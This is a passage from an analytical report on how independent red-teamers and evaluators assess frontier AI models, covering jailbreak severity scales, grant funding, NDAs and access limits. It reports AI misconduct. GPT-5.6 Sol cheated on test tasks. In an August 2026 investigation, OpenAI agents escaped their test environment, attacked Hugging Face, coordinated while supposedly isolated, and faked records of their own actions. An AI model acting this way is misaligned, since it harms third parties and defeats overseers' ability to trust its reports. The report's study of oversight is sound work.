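An assessor scores the jailbreak in each category, and the combined scores place it in a tier. The announcement doesn't give the formula, but the categories closely match those in a draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, which shows one way to combine the scores. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero for capability gain, and the assessment stops there. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to determine a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if no fix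 is available soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated high. The same jailbreak would now rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall over time even if the model's safeguards don't improve.

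Adding the scores also means that keeping a jailbreak secret can lower its rating. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since attackers can use a public technique immediately. It is less suitable for judging the safeguards, because the model's weakness is the same whether or not the jailbreak is public.

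A common scale could still make results like those for GPT-6 Astra easier to interpret, because readers could compare what the outside firms found with the jailbreaks OpenAI's own testers found. This would work only if different assessors rated the same jailbreak similarly, which the Forum says it is still testing.

The Forum calls Version 1.0 preliminary and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. It will review them in consultation with its members, whose models the framework will be used to judge.

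### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023, with more than $10 million in initial funding. The money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. However, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed the money. The announcement did not break the total down by donor.

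The founders presented the Fund as "an important part of fulfilling" their White House pledge to help third parties discover and report vulnerabilities. It would focus mainly on new evaluations and new red teaming techniques. Grants cover only part of that pledge. They can help researchers find vulnerabilities, but they don't provide the other things researchers need, which are somewhere to report a flaw and some assurance that the company will not take action against them.

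The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the Fund at first. The founders said that independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience would advise it. The first grants went to researchers whom the Fund had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024. These grants funded work on methods of evaluating models, including red teaming and benchmarks. The Fund would support research only on deployed versions of models, so its grants could not pay for the pre-release testing that the companies had promised in 2023.

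That round distributed $4 million among 12 recipients. The annual report describes two projects the Fund supported. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of them with original photographs or microscope images. Nemesys Insights assembled about 1,000 prompts about bacterial weapons, but withheld the data pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous. Both projects give companies and other testers material they can reuse on later models, which a single red-teaming campaign often does not.

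In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum, whose board consists of company staff, took over management of the Fund. The Forum therefore completed the second round, for which the Fund had invited proposals in late 2024. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million in total. The Forum called the selection "rigorous" but did not name the reviewers or publish the size of each grant.

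Faculty AI's "Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks" is the only one of the 11 project titles that mentions red teaming. FAR.AI's study of the "Safety-Adversary Gap" in language models probably also involves attacks on safeguards. Of the other nine projects, five concern benchmarks, evaluations or studies of how much AI helps people with a task, three concern monitoring AI agents or governing groups of them, and one concerns detecting biological threats. Better evaluations also serve the Fund's purpose, but judging by the titles, which are a rough guide to content, only one or two grants in this round went to red teaming, which the founders had named as a primary focus.

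The annual report puts the second round at more than $5.2 million, which brings the two rounds to about $9.2 million. It also says the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the Fund, and describes the Fund as a $12 million initiative. The report does not explain why these figures differ, but administrative costs or other grants could account for the difference. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent obstacles to safety research.

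Several grant recipients also assess the models of the companies that funded the grants. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio received one to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. Both tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI the following year. FAR.AI publishes a ranking of model safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) launched the ranking and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The overlap exists partly because few organisations can do this work, and it does not show that the grants influenced any finding. Still, some of the best-known outside assessors have received money from a fund that the companies they assess helped to create, and those companies now oversee the fund's manager.

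## Can testers chosen and bound by the company give independent assurance?

A company can use red teaming to find flaws, or to persuade outsiders that a model is safe. The testers' independence matters much more for the second purpose. When testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI could reproduce the fault and fix it, regardless of who had chosen or paid the testers. A report of few flaws is harder to interpret, because the model may have few flaws, or the testers may have lacked the right skills, looked in the wrong places, had too little time or been unable to publish what they found.

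Outsiders can rely on a clean result only if the company did not control the factors that could have produced it. The five to check are who selects the testers, who sets the scope, who controls access and time, who pays, and who decides on publication.

### Selection, scope and access

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six early exercises, four of which also appear in the Forum's first brief, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no common standard for reporting results. The organisers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases, and a full set of 38,961 attacks in one. Every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

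Feffer and colleagues found that the choice of testers affected what they looked for. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stay with risks where they could get a harmful answer quickly, while experts explored other risks in more depth. The paper also argues that in-house teams will probably never recommend blocking a release, because of their conflicting interests, and that outsiders who might recommend it often lack the power to block one. The study relies on what companies chose to disclose and doesn't compare company-picked and independently picked teams on the same model, so it gives good reason to expect bias from selection but cannot measure its size.

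OpenAI's control over scope is clearest in the gpt-oss review. METR (2025) called its remit "intentionally narrow". METR made 17 recommendations under OpenAI guidelines that set out which would count as in scope. The review covered whether a retrained model could exceed the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, but not whether OpenAI had set those thresholds in the right place.

Access has improved since 2024. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It had worked under NDAs, with no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the release decision.

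Stein-Perlman's complaint is now out of date. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists eleven evaluations in partnership with developers between August 2024 and September 2026. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

The argument has moved on to how much access evaluators need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews public evaluation reports and earlier research, and distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.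 According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Their scale for model access has three levels:

- **Black-box:** evaluators send requests and read what the model writes.
- **Grey-box:** they also get limited access to the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or can retrain it on their own data.
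- **White-box:** they can examine and alter its internal states.

OpenAI gives some assessors chains of thought and versions of its models without safeguards, but on this scale that still counts as black-box access. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives (dangerous capabilities that a test misses). They base this on earlier technical research and did not test how many more flaws evaluators find at each level of access.

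### What the contracts let assessors publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. One excerpt lets an assessor use its results for non-commercial research but requires OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes or discloses them. The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, as is anything the assessor creates or discovers by using those models. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor would ordinarily need permission to disclose them.

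Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after a disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. It also exempts non-commercial research based on a publicly released version of OpenAI's technology. The assessor may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but the published excerpts contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator.

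Suppose an assessor tests an OpenAI model with and without safeguards, and the version without safeguards gives expert help with a dangerous virus. The assessor cannot publish either set of results before the model's release without OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI then releases the safeguarded version in June. That version is no longer a "non-public" model, and the exemption for public technology would let the assessor publish results from it. Under the first excerpt, the assessor would still need written approval. The excerpts use different names for the parties, which suggests that they come from different contracts, so some assessors may have more freedom than others.

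The virus finding stays confidential after June because OpenAI never released the version that produced it. The assessor could test the public model instead, but would have to get past its safeguards. Once the two-year limit expired, the assessor could publish the original finding unless it counted as a trade secret, but by then newer models would probably have replaced this one. The restrictions are therefore tightest before launch, when a public warning could do the most good.

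OpenAI argues that NDAs let it share confidential information and give testers deeper access. It reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after such reviews. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

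METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that unflattering results can be published after OpenAI's review. METR (2026) found that the model cheated on test tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR also tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust.

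METR explained in a footnote that it had an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for confidential material but not judge the conclusions. Legally, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI says these reviews also cover factual accuracy, which gives it more room to dispute a passage than METR's understanding did.

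Other arrangements have allowed open disagreement. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report. METR could therefore see what was withheld from readers, and it commented publicly on the redactions.

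### Does it matter who pays?

OpenAI's promise not to tie payment to results rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an assessor may still want to be hired again. The best evidence on that incentive comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions for the state regulator. Under rules that looked strict, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

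*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year randomised experiment with 473 plants. In each of two regions, half the plants kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

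Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

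The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions against a legal limit, but nobody knows how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered in an AI model, so a second team could repeat the first team's tests and miss the same ones.

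The Gujarat market was also unusually bad. Plants often paid less than a proper audit would have cost, which suggests that some auditors skipped measurements. The figure of 29% is therefore a poor guide to AI assessors, and there is no comparable evidence that they falsify results. But the incentive to please a repeat client exists in both markets, and Gujarat's experience gives reason to doubt that professional rules alone, such as those in Illinois's audit law, can remove it while the client chooses the auditor.

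METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from companies for its evaluations. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or directed by them. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models and depends on the companies for access to unreleased ones.

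### METR inside OpenAI

METR's investigation in August 2026 shows how much access an unpaid assessor with a strong reputation can get. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises.

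METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. OpenAI fixed the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover the security failures, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms in general.

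The investigators initially had two days and a selected set of about 80 agent transcripts. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 others. On a second visit, they traced a sample of messages and estimated that their transcripts still covered less than half of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to examine a fuller set. By the end of their sixth day on site, they had about 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

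The extra access changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions. If the work had stopped after two days, an outside report could have missed this without anyone concealing it. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the incident. They warned that its summaries might be too charitable and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

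Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its 37-page account on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had no mandate to check it. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack, which a company would be unlikely to publicize by choice. They also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their analysis said so.

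But METR acknowledged a pressure that readers cannot see from the redactions. No fee was involved, but METR needs future access to companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This worry affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disagreed about whether to call it independent. One argued against doing so because OpenAI controlled redactions and future access, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate. A full investigation of the kind METR proposed in July would also trace the behaviour to its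 causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but because OpenAI limited its scope, it cannot show whether the company has fixed the causes.

### Possible remedies

A regulator or another outside body could choose the assessor, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would weaken the incentive to please the client, but there may not be enough assessors. A biosecurity laboratory cannot replace a team that studies deception by AI models, so assigning assessors at random from a small pool could give the job to the wrong people. The draft bill in Congress would let developers choose from a government-approved pool, which could guarantee competence but would leave assessors with an incentive to please the client.

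Pooled funding would reduce the risk that an assessor loses income after an unwelcome report. The AI Safety Fund already pools money, though the companies oversee its manager. A stronger version would give control of the money to people with no stake in the results. But funding alone does not give assessors access. METR has substantial funds of its own and still has to negotiate with OpenAI over what it can see.

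A law could require access, or companies could agree to a common minimum. METR staff helped write AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed a simpler rule, under which at least one person at METR would get access to a model once ten people at the company can use it. The commenter also recalled that it had been hard to keep a model available to METR while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. A month of outside testing close to a launch also takes up staff time and may delay the release.

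Companies also have security reasons for limiting access. Jailbreaks could leak, and an evaluator with grey-box access might be able to work out details of a model's design. Such security concerns are realistic. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, supervising evaluators on site and giving them accounts that expire.

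Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train a later model to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information. Hidden prompts would make such access more useful, but the company could still choose the evaluator and restrict what the evaluator published.

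Publication rights would address that restriction directly. A contract could give the company a fixed period to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but no power to block a conclusion about risk. Some conclusions are themselves hazardous, such as the finding that a particular method reliably gets a model to help with a pathogen. In those cases, the assessor could publish the severity of the problem and withhold the method, and an outside reviewer could settle disputes over redactions. OpenAI and METR came close to this in August by working out wording together, but OpenAI kept the final say.

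Outside testers can test public models without an invitation. FAR.AI's ranking of safeguards is one example, and METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen three times with no company involvement. Such testers can choose their own questions and publish without the company's approval. But they can test a model only after its release, and its safeguards may prevent them from seeing what the underlying model can do.

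Independent researchers may break a company's terms of service by testing its models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that these terms and their enforcement discourage good-faith research. They want companies to promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers working in the public interest or take legal action against them. The main objection is that a researcher testing a safeguard may send the same requests as an attacker. A company could ask researchers to register, but it would then be choosing the testers again, so an outside body such as a university would have to vet them.
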